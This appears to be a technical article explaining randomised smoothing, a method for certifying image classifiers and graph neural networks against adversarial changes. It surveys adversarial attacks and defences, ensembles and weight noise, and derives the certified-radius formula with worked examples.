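# Randomised smoothing: certifying classifiers and graph neural networks by voting over noisy inputs

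## Adversarial changes, certificates and graph neural networks

Randomised smoothing is a method for proving that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, for example by identifying the animal in a photograph or the subject of a scientific paper. The method runs an ordinary classifier (the base classifier, f) on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common class. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, g, and the vote share of the leading class determines how large a change g provably withstands. Researchers developed the method on images between 2017 and 2019. In 2020 they began extending it to graphs, where an attacker adds or deletes links instead of changing the brightness of pixels.

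### How a small change flips an answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a wrong class of their choosing. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a very small change that left the image hard to tell from the original.

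The direction of a change matters much more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a person could hardly read them, but the classifier still got 51% right. Changes designed to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%, though they were about sixteen times smaller. The researchers described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" near an input that random sampling rarely hits. Randomised smoothing relies on this because a pocket cannot change the result of the vote if few random copies land in it.

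A linear classifier shows how small changes to many inputs add up. It multiplies each of the n input numbers by a weight, adds the products into a score, and picks a class by the score's sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered an attacker who may shift every number by at most ε. Shifting each number up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where it is negative raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. If ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score rises by about 0.8 for a digit image of 784 pixels, and by about 150 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers.

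To attack a neural network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error grows as each pixel changes. The "fast gradient sign method" shifts every pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, and the shift was visible but left the digits readable. For a photograph of a panda, ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to make a network label it a gibbon. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reprints the panda result.

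It is doubtful that deep networks fail for the same reason as linear ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found more bends in the attack direction than in a random one. Researchers are still studying the cause, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five earlier attempts to explain it. Randomised smoothing does not depend on the cause, because its guarantee requires no assumptions about how f works.

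### Why testing against known attacks fell short

The standard way to test a defence is to attack it with projected gradient descent. This method changes the input slightly to raise the network's error, moves the result back within the permitted distance if needed, and repeats both steps hundreds or thousands of times. By 2018 many defences appeared to withstand it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine such defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, which kept attacks from finding adversarial examples that still existed. Some defences, for instance, clean the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Because the step's output resembles its input, the attacker can keep the step when running the classifier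 and ignore it when computing the gradient. If a defence alters the input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, so randomness alone is no protection. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly, held up better, with 47% accuracy on small colour images when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031.

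The field then adopted adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they studied, even though almost all had come with adaptive evaluations. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports that later analysis showed over thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

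The pattern makes sense because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one change that works, while a defender must show that none does. If an attack fails, the classifier may be robust or the attack may have been poor, and the test result looks the same either way.

### Threat models, norms and certificates

A proof needs a precise threat model, which is the set of changes that the attacker may make to the input or the training data. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, which alters the resulting model. Most work on defences assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and all its weights.

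For changes to an input, the threat model usually limits the size of the change, measured by a norm. Let δ be the list of differences between the altered input and the original. The four common norms each measure the size of δ differently. The first is not strictly a norm, since doubling δ does not double it, but it is conventionally called one.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ = (3, −4, 0, 0) |
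|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of entries that are not zero | 2 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute values | 7 |
| l2 | square root of the sum of squares, i.e. straight-line distance | 5 |
| l-infinity | largest absolute value | 4 |

A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same under every change the threat model allows. The certified radius is the largest size of change that the certificate covers. For images the radius is a distance, usually in l2, and for graphs it is the number of edits (l0).

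The guarantee a radius gives depends on the norm. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that an l2 radius of 1.0 would let an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A change of the same l2 size spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour photograph would alter each number by less than one step.

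A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that returned "panda" for every image would have an unlimited certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the fraction of test inputs for which the classifier's answer is both correct and certified at a stated radius. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, one smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 67% of images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5. So for about 18% of the images, its answer was correct but not certified at that radius.

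A successful attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's true robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

### Exact, conservative and black-box certification

Two families of methods certify a neural network by analysing its internals. Both examine how far the permitted changes can lower the margin, which is the network's score for the predicted class minus its score for a rival class. If the margin stays above zero for every rival, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

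Exact methods use logical search or integer programming to compute the lowest margin itself, so they always return a definite yes or no. However, Anderson and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that in the worst case the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods in 2019 could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations (the numbers that the network's units pass on), and even those networks had to be trained in a way that made them less expressive.

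Conservative methods compute a lower bound on the margin and certify the prediction only if that bound is positive. They can therefore fail to certify a safe prediction, as a toy case shows. Let the input be a single number x between −1 and 1, and let the margin be ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, where ReLU(x), a standard component of neural networks, equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The margin never drops below 0.5, so the prediction is safe. A method that tracks only intervals uses the ranges 0 to 1 for ReLU(x) and −1 to 1 for −x, ignoring that both terms depend on the same x. This gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the method cannot certify the prediction. In a deep network, this looseness tends to build up from layer to layer. Tighter relaxations exist, but they take more computation, and most methods need adapting to each new architecture. As of 2019, nobody had made a conservative method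 work on a network large enough for ImageNet.

Randomised smoothing treats f as a black box, feeding it noisy copies of the input and counting the answers, so it works with any classifier that can be run many times. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not f. Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the procedure estimates them from samples and accepts a small probability, alpha, of issuing a false certificate. It abstains, giving no answer, when the sampled votes do not settle the result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the certified radii as typically smaller than changes the eye would miss, and the computing overhead as substantial. It also criticises adversarial training for scaling poorly with model size and reducing accuracy on unaltered inputs.

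According to Cohen and colleagues, Cao and Gong (2017) and Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed techniques similar to randomised smoothing as heuristic defences, without a guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues obtained the first guarantee from differential privacy, a theory that limits how far one record in a database can shift the output of a randomised computation. They applied it to images by treating pixels as records, and also trained the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger l2 radius. Both guarantees were loose because g was always more robust than they indicated. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee, which gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify under Gaussian noise. Researchers extended the method to graphs from 2020. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against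 Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) replaced Gaussian noise with random flips of edges, since an edge is either present or absent.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Its adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Its feature matrix X has a row for every node, listing that node's attributes. In Cora, a widely used benchmark, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the 5,429 edges are citations, and each row of X records which of 1,433 words a paper contains.

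A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the general scheme. Each node v holds a state h_v, which starts as its features. In one round, v adds up a message from every neighbour w, and then combines the sum with its old state:

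m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over the neighbours w of v

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here e_vw stands for the features of the edge, if it has any, and training determines the functions M and U.

For example, a graph of four nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4, has an adjacency matrix A with rows 0100, 1010, 0101 and 0010. Node 1 starts with the feature 18 and the others with 0. In each round, every node replaces its value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. After two rounds, a node is classified as "red" if its value exceeds 1 and "blue" otherwise.

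| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 7.5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| After two rounds, without edge 1–2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graph has three red nodes when all its edges are present. Deleting only edge 1–2 turns nodes 2 and 3 blue. Node 3 is not an endpoint of that edge, but the change reaches it through node 2 in the second round.

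Real networks spread the effect at least as far. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), a node's output after k layers can depend on every node within k steps of it. The GCN also scales each message according to how many edges the sending and receiving nodes have. Deleting edge 1–2 would therefore change the weight of node 2's message to node 3 in the first round, and could affect node 4 by the second.

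The example is a case of node classification, where the model predicts a label for each node in a graph. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. For this task, the network ends with a readout, a function that combines the final states of all the nodes into a single output that does not depend on their order. One changed edge can alter the predictions for many nodes in node classification, or the graph's single label in graph classification.

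Attackers gain room from this coupling. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, separate the target, the node whose label the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, whose edges and features the attacker controls. A fraudster might hijack a few accounts in a social network and use them to change the prediction for another account that he cannot touch. The choice of edits is also enormous. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, and an attacker without further restrictions could flip any of them, adding an edge where there is none or deleting one of the 5,429 that exist. The size of such an attack is the number of flipped pairs, an l0 count. (Some papers count entries of A instead and get twice the number, because A records every edge in two places.)

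Defences for GNNs, like those for image classifiers, have fared badly against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences, picked seven before running any experiment, and built an adaptive attack for each. All seven were less robust than their papers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN. One of the seven removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to insert such edges. An attacker who knows this can insert edges only between nodes whose features are similar enough to pass the filter.

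Evasion and poisoning are also harder to separate on graphs than on images. Training on Cora usually uses the labels of only 20 papers per class, but the features and citations of every paper, including the test papers. An attacker who edits the graph before training therefore changes both the test inputs and the learned weights, so Zügner and colleagues retrained the model on the altered graph when they measured the damage. A certificate that treats the trained weights as fixed covers only evasion.

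## Building a vote over noisy copies of one input

For Gaussian noise at a chosen level σ, the exact definition of the smoothed classifier g is:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of ε is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability P(f(x + ε) = c) is the vote share of class c. Cohen and colleagues leave g undefined where two classes tie for the lead.

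The vote gives no special weight to f's answer at x itself. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, the noise ε typically has an l2 length of about 194, so nearly every copy lies far from the original. The changes that g provably withstands are much smaller, often around 1 in length. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

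### What the vote repairs and what it leaves alone

As a one-dimensional example, let f return B for numbers between 0.30 and 0.32 and A for all others, and let σ = 0.5. At x = 0.31, f returns B. A noisy copy of x stays inside the interval only if the noise is between −0.01 and 0.01, which is within 0.02 standard deviations of zero. This has probability 2Φ(0.02) − 1 ≈ 0.016, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z. So B gets 1.6% of the votes, A gets 98.4%, and g returns A. B would get half the votes at x if its interval were centred there and about 0.67 wide.

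This corrects f only if B is the wrong answer between 0.30 and 0.32. If B is correct there, smoothing makes g wrong where f was right, because it erases any region that is narrow compared with σ.

Now suppose f outputs B below 0.30 and A above it. At x = 0.31, f labels a noisy copy A whenever the noise exceeds −0.01, so A wins with Φ(0.02) ≈ 50.8% of the votes. At x = 0.29, A loses with 49.2%. The smoothed classifier switches at the same point as f, so if the correct threshold is 0.32, both are wrong at 0.31.

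The same holds for any two-class linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and answers A if the score is positive. The noise adds a Gaussian term to the score with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the l2 norm of the weights. The vote share of A is therefore Φ((w·x + b)/(σ‖w‖)), which exceeds one half exactly when the score is positive. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that g and f are identical, so smoothing would not have protected the linear model for 3s and 7s that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked.

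### One network as an ensemble

An ensemble combines the answers of several classifiers. In g, each value of ε defines one member, which shifts its input by ε and then runs f. All members share one set of trained weights, so the defender trains once and can draw as many members as the computing budget allows.

Bagging, an older ensemble method, trains each member on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and then gives every member the same unaltered input. This makes the vote less sensitive to which examples happened to be in the training data. But an attacker who changes the input changes it for every member, and nothing limits how many members switch their answer.

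Smoothing limits how much an attacker can change the vote. Moving x by a small δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. If σ = 0.5 and δ has an l2 length of 0.1, no class can gain or lose more than about 8 percentage points of the vote, whatever f is. At x = 0.31 in the interval example, A leads by 96.8 points, so a change of that size cannot alter the result. The certified radius comes from a sharper version of this argument.

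Random self-ensemble, a heuristic defence that preceded smoothing, also reuses a single network. It adds noise before the network's layers and averages the predictions from several passes. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the base classifier f to be random, so a network with internal noise can still serve as f if the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the input.

### Ideal and sampled votes

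The definition of g describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, which the defender estimates by counting the answers on a finite sample.

The count is more likely to pick the wrong winner when the ideal vote is close. Among 1,000 copies of x = 0.31 in the interval example, B gets about 16 votes, give or take 4, and has no realistic chance of winning. In the threshold example, the ideal share of A is 50.8%, and B wins a vote of 1,000 copies about 30% of the time. The certificate concerns the ideal vote, so the defender needs to compute a statistical lower bound on p_A from the count. Drawing more copies tightens that bound but doesn't change p_A, which the defender can raise only by changing f or the noise.

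### Hard votes and averaged scores

So far each copy has counted as one whole vote for its top class, which is called a hard vote. We can instead average the class scores that f assigns to the copies, which are usually probabilities between 0 and 1. The two rules can give different results. Suppose f gives class A probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 on three copies, and gives the rest to class B. A wins the hard vote by two to one, but B wins on average score, by 0.60 to 0.40.

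Hard votes need only a label from f, so f can be a remote service that returns nothing else. Each noisy copy either votes for A or does not, so the number of votes for A follows a binomial distribution, for which exact confidence bounds exist.

Unlike a count of labels, which changes in jumps, an averaged score varies smoothly with the network's weights, so training can raise it directly. Averaging scores also makes it possible to certify the confidence itself, for instance that the score of A stays above 0.8. The guarantee carries over because, as Cohen and colleagues note, Φ⁻¹ of an averaged score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Hard votes are the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

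This result requires scores between 0 and 1. Logits, the raw scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities, are unbounded, so a single copy with a very large logit could dominate the average. The binomial confidence bound also does not apply to averaged scores, because individual scores can be fractional.

### Several trained networks inside f

Since f can be any classifier, it can be an ensemble of separately trained networks. Each noisy copy then goes through all the networks, their combined answer counts as one vote, and g takes the majority vote over the copies.

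Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, combine the networks' class probabilities with learned weights, a method they call SWEEN. They point out that, for averaged scores, smoothing a weighted average of networks gives the same result as smoothing each network and then averaging them with the same weights.

With hard votes the order matters, and combining the networks before the vote over copies can raise the winning class's share. Suppose three networks each predict A on 70% of the copies and err independently. Averaging their vote shares leaves A at 70%. Taking the majority label on each copy first gives A the copy whenever at least two networks predict it, which happens 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time.

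Real networks err together more often than that. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, work out the effect for correlated networks whose logits the ensemble averages. Take the margin, the score of A minus the score of a rival, and suppose that for each of k networks it has mean μ and variance s², with correlation ζ between any two networks. Averaging leaves the mean at μ. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

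variance of the average = (k·s² + k(k − 1)·ζ·s²) / k² = s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

The variance falls from s² for a single network towards ζs² as the ensemble grows. If ζ = 1, the networks are interchangeable and averaging them does not reduce the variance.

A copy votes for A when its margin is positive. If margins are Gaussian and there is only one rival, p_A is Φ(μ divided by the standard deviation), so a smaller variance raises p_A whenever μ is positive. For μ = s = 1 and ζ = 0.5, the formula gives:

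| Networks inside f | Variance of the margin | p_A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 89.0% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 91.1% |
| no limit | 0.50 | 92.1% |

Three networks give more than half of the possible gain. If μ is negative, so that the networks on average score the rival higher than A, then by the same calculation A's share falls from 15.9% with one network to 8.9% with ten.

Horváth and colleagues split the variance into a part from the random seed used in training and a part from the smoothing noise, and apply the formula to each. They checked this model on 50 networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each of 100 images. It fit very well at σ = 0.25 and somewhat less well at σ = 1.0, where the average shift in scores caused by the noise is no longer zero. For one image, the model predicts that going from one network to 50 raises the expected certified radius by 191%. Drawing 50 times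 as many copies for a single network raises it by only 28%, because extra copies cannot change p_A.

### Measured gains and costs

Both groups report the average certified radius, which is the mean over test images with misclassified images counted as zero. They tested on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The networks are ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers in which the number gives the layers. For networks trained simply on noisy images, the results were:

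| Study and ensemble | Data | σ | Best single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues, ten ResNet-110s | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.648 |
| Liu and colleagues, eight ResNet-110s | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.581 | 0.691 |
| Horváth and colleagues, three ResNet-50s | ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.968 |
| Liu and colleagues, three ResNet-50s | ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.816 |

The gains range from 11% to 21% and come from networks that differ only in their random seeds. In the first row, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 42.2% to 49.8%.

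An ensemble helps less when its networks are better trained. Horváth and colleagues also used consistency training, which penalises a network for giving different predictions on different noisy copies of an input. Ten such networks reached an average radius of 0.756, against 0.708 for one. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose only from 48.8% to 49.4%, a difference of three of the 500 test images. A single network with consistency training also beat the ensemble of ten without it and needed a tenth of the computation to certify, so a defender with limited computation would do better to improve the training first.

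Certification time grows in proportion to the number of networks. On one graphics card, Horváth and colleagues needed 4.12 hours to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images with one ResNet-110 and 41.2 hours with ten. To save time, they run the networks in order of accuracy and stop if the first few agree on a class. Stopping after five of the ten cut the time by a factor of 1.6 with no loss in average radius. Stopping after two cut it by a factor of 3.3 and kept 81% of the ensemble's gain. The guarantee still holds because the ensemble with its stopping rule is a fixed function of the input.

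Liu and colleagues use a similar early-stopping rule that runs the networks in order of their weights. Without early stopping, their ensemble of six needs 600,600 network evaluations per image. At σ = 0.5, early stopping reduced this to about 350,000 and lowered the average radius from 0.680 to 0.672.

Using small networks can offset some of the extra computation. Liu and colleagues trained an ensemble of three ResNets, with 20, 26 and 32 layers, in 33.9 hours and matched the average radius of a ResNet-110 that took 49.4 hours. They also prove that enough randomly drawn networks, suitably weighted, come within any chosen distance of the best possible mixture. The number required grows as the inverse fourth power of that distance, so the result is less useful for ensembles this small.

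Horváth and colleagues object that SWEEN does not give high-confidence certificates for individual inputs, because its analysis leaves out sampling error and the correction needed when making several estimates at once. This objection looks too strong for the experiments by Liu and colleagues. They report certifying the combined classifier with the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, and a SWEEN ensemble is an ordinary base classifier once its weights are fixed. The gap would be serious if the defender estimated each network's vote shares separately and then added them up.

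Both methods use one σ for every input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) identifies this as a limitation of ensembles and of most other work on smoothing.

### Adding noise to the weights as well

A certificate covers one input at a time and does not indicate how often g will be right on new data. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) addresses both certification and accuracy on new data with PAC-Bayes, a theory that bounds the error of randomly drawn classifiers on unseen data. In the paper's vote, every member gets Gaussian noise on its weights as well as on its input, so the members are slightly different networks.

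Their main theorem holds with probability at least 1 − q over the draw of the m training examples. It covers the error on new data when an attacker may change each input by any amount within its certified radius:

error under attack ≤ margin error on the training data + a term of order √((C + ln(nm/q)) / (m − 1))

The margin error is the fraction of training examples that the vote gets wrong when the true class must win by a set margin. The network has n layers, and C grows with the size of its weights, particularly their spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Smaller spectral norms allow a larger σ, which tightens the bound and enlarges the radius. The proof assumes two classes and a fully connected network, and the result leaves out constant factors, so it can be used to see what helps but not to predict an error rate.

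The theorem's radius is also smaller than it has to be. For the vote shares in the interval example (98.4% and 1.6%, with σ = 0.5), Jin and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 0.83, while Cohen and colleagues' gives 1.07. The larger radius also holds for this vote, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows f to be random, and a network with random weights is a random f.

Jin and colleagues test a training method based on the theorem. They add a penalty that lowers the spectral norms by discouraging similar rows in the network's overall weight matrix. The penalty lengthened training by 0.5% to 3.3%. It preserved accuracy and gave what they call a "modest increase" in certified radius on all four image datasets they tried, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They warn against comparing their figures with those for standard smoothing, because they certified a different kind of vote with their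 own formula.

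## Turning the vote share into a certified radius

For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far an attacker must shift x before the leading class can lose. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and returns each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A at x + δ for every change δ whose l2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

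The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian draw stays below with probability p:

| p | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ⁻¹(p) | −1.64 | −1.28 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

When the vote share p_A is close to 1, small increases in it enlarge the radius considerably. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76 to Φ⁻¹(p_A), almost as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. The radius becomes infinite only when p_A = 1, which requires f to return A almost everywhere, because Gaussian noise can land in any region.

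With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A vote share of 0.9 with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

### Proof for two classes

Suppose an attacker shifts the input x by a fixed δ. The attack succeeds if A's share of the vote drops to one half or lower at x + δ. The defender knows only A's share at x, and many classifiers other than f have that same share. The proof therefore uses the worst case, the classifier among these that gives A the smallest share at x + δ. If A still has a majority under that classifier, it also has one under f.

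Finding the worst classifier means choosing which points to label A. Every point z has two densities, one for noisy copies of x and one for noisy copies of x + δ. Dividing the second by the first gives

ratio(z) = exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²)

The product δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift. The ratio therefore increases as z moves in that direction and stays constant as z moves perpendicular to it.

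For a fixed share at x, A's share at x + δ is smallest when the label A goes to the points with the lowest ratio. Suppose one region holds 10% of the copies of x and 2% of the copies of x + δ, while another holds 10% and 30%. Moving the label A from the second region to the first leaves A's share at x unchanged and lowers its share at x + δ by 28 percentage points. When no such swap can lower the share further, the points labelled A are exactly those whose ratio is at most some threshold t. Because the ratio changes only along δ, these points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

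This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. It gives the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. To prove it, let H be the half-space with share p_A at x, and let K be the set of points that f labels A.

1. K includes some points outside H and omits some points inside it. Since K's share at x is at least p_A, the added points hold at least as many copies of x as the omitted ones.
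2. Every added point has a ratio above t, and every omitted point has a ratio of at most t.
3. So the added points also hold at least as many copies of x + δ as the omitted ones, and K's share at x + δ is at least as large as H's.

If f is itself random, the same argument works with each point counted by the probability that f labels it A.

The rest of the problem is one-dimensional. Measured along δ, the copies of x follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. For H to have share p_A, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Shifting the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ brings its centre that much closer, so A's share becomes

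Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.3 leaves A at least 75% of the votes, a shift of 0.5 leaves it at least 61%, and a shift of 0.64 can bring it down to 50%.

### More than two classes

With several classes, A can lose without falling to one half, and it can also survive below one half if its rivals split the remaining votes. Cohen and colleagues apply the lemma twice. The worst case for A puts it in a half-space on the side away from the shift, as before. The best case for a rival B puts B in a half-space on the side that the shift moves towards. The two shares after the shift are then

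A: at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

B: at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

A stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula, which includes a factor of one half because A falls and B rises at the same time.

Suppose σ = 0.5, class A has 0.8 of the votes and the runner-up, B, has at most 0.05. The radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.64) = 0.62. At that distance, in the worst case, A and B tie at about 34% of the votes each, and other classes get the rest.

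A defender who knows only that A has 0.8 of the vote must allow for a single rival holding the other 0.2. The radius is then 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42, a third smaller. Cohen and colleagues still use this simpler bound because they observed that the votes A does not get usually go to one runner-up.

### What the formula can miss

The guarantee is tight, meaning that no one can derive a larger radius from the shares p_A and p_B alone. For any δ longer than R, Cohen and colleagues show that the half-space classifier from the proof has exactly these shares at x, but its smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. The shifts that the shares can certify therefore form exactly an l2 ball.

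The trained network f is only one of the classifiers with these shares, and its smoothed version may be far more robust than the worst of them. The two earlier one-dimensional examples, both with σ = 0.5, show the extremes. In the threshold example, A's share at x = 0.31 is Φ(0.02). The formula gives 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, exactly the distance to the threshold at 0.30. For every two-class linear classifier, the formula likewise gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

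In the interval example, where f returns B only between 0.30 and 0.32, the formula gives a radius of 1.07 at x = 0.31, but the true radius is infinite. B's share is largest when the noise is centred on its interval, as it is at x = 0.31, so no shift can change the answer of g.

Widening B's interval to 0.66 raises its vote share to 49.1% at the centre, and its share is lower everywhere else. The true radius is therefore still infinite, but the certified radius falls to 0.012. Cohen and colleagues prove that a construction of this kind can make the certified radius arbitrarily small.

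Cohen and colleagues tested how far the certified radius falls short of the true radius on a real network by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, using a version of projected gradient descent. They took images that the classifier got right and certified at some radius R, and searched for adversarial examples within a multiple of R. They found adversarial examples for 17% of the images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R. The certificate therefore covered at least half of the true radius for about half the images. For the rest, the true radius may or may not exceed 2R, because the attack could have missed adversarial examples.

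Better attacks may exist. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) criticise an attack objective that Cohen and colleagues had suggested. Under that objective, the attacker looks for a shift that maximises f's average loss on noisy copies, where the loss on a copy is minus the logarithm of the probability f gives the true class. A few copies with very high loss can dominate that average without changing the vote.

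For example, f might give the true class a probability of 0.4 on every copy under one shift. Under another, it might give 0.9 on 80% of the copies and 0.001 on the rest. The average loss is 0.92 for the first shift and 1.47 for the second, so the attacker would choose the second. But the second shift leaves the true class with an average probability of 0.72, while the first lowers it to 0.4 and could flip the answer. Salman and colleagues average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which ranks the two shifts correctly. They report that this makes a crucial difference in practice.

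### A second proof, from the slope of the smoothed score

The same guarantee follows from a limit on how fast Φ⁻¹ of an averaged score can change. Let h be any function that gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and let the smoothed score s(x) be the average of h over noisy copies of x. Then Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. If h is 1 where f returns A and 0 elsewhere, s(x) is the vote share of A. Salman and colleagues published results that amount to this limit, as did Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*.

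The proof needs only the slope of s at a single point. Take a direction u of length 1.

1. By Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian averages, the slope of s along u is the average of h(x + ε)·(u·ε), divided by σ². Noisy copies on the far side in direction u push the slope up, and copies on the near side push it down.
2. Suppose s(x) = p. The slope is largest when h is 1 on the p of the copies that lie furthest along u, and 0 on the others. That is again a half-space, and its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.
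3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two slopes cancels φ and leaves at most 1/σ.

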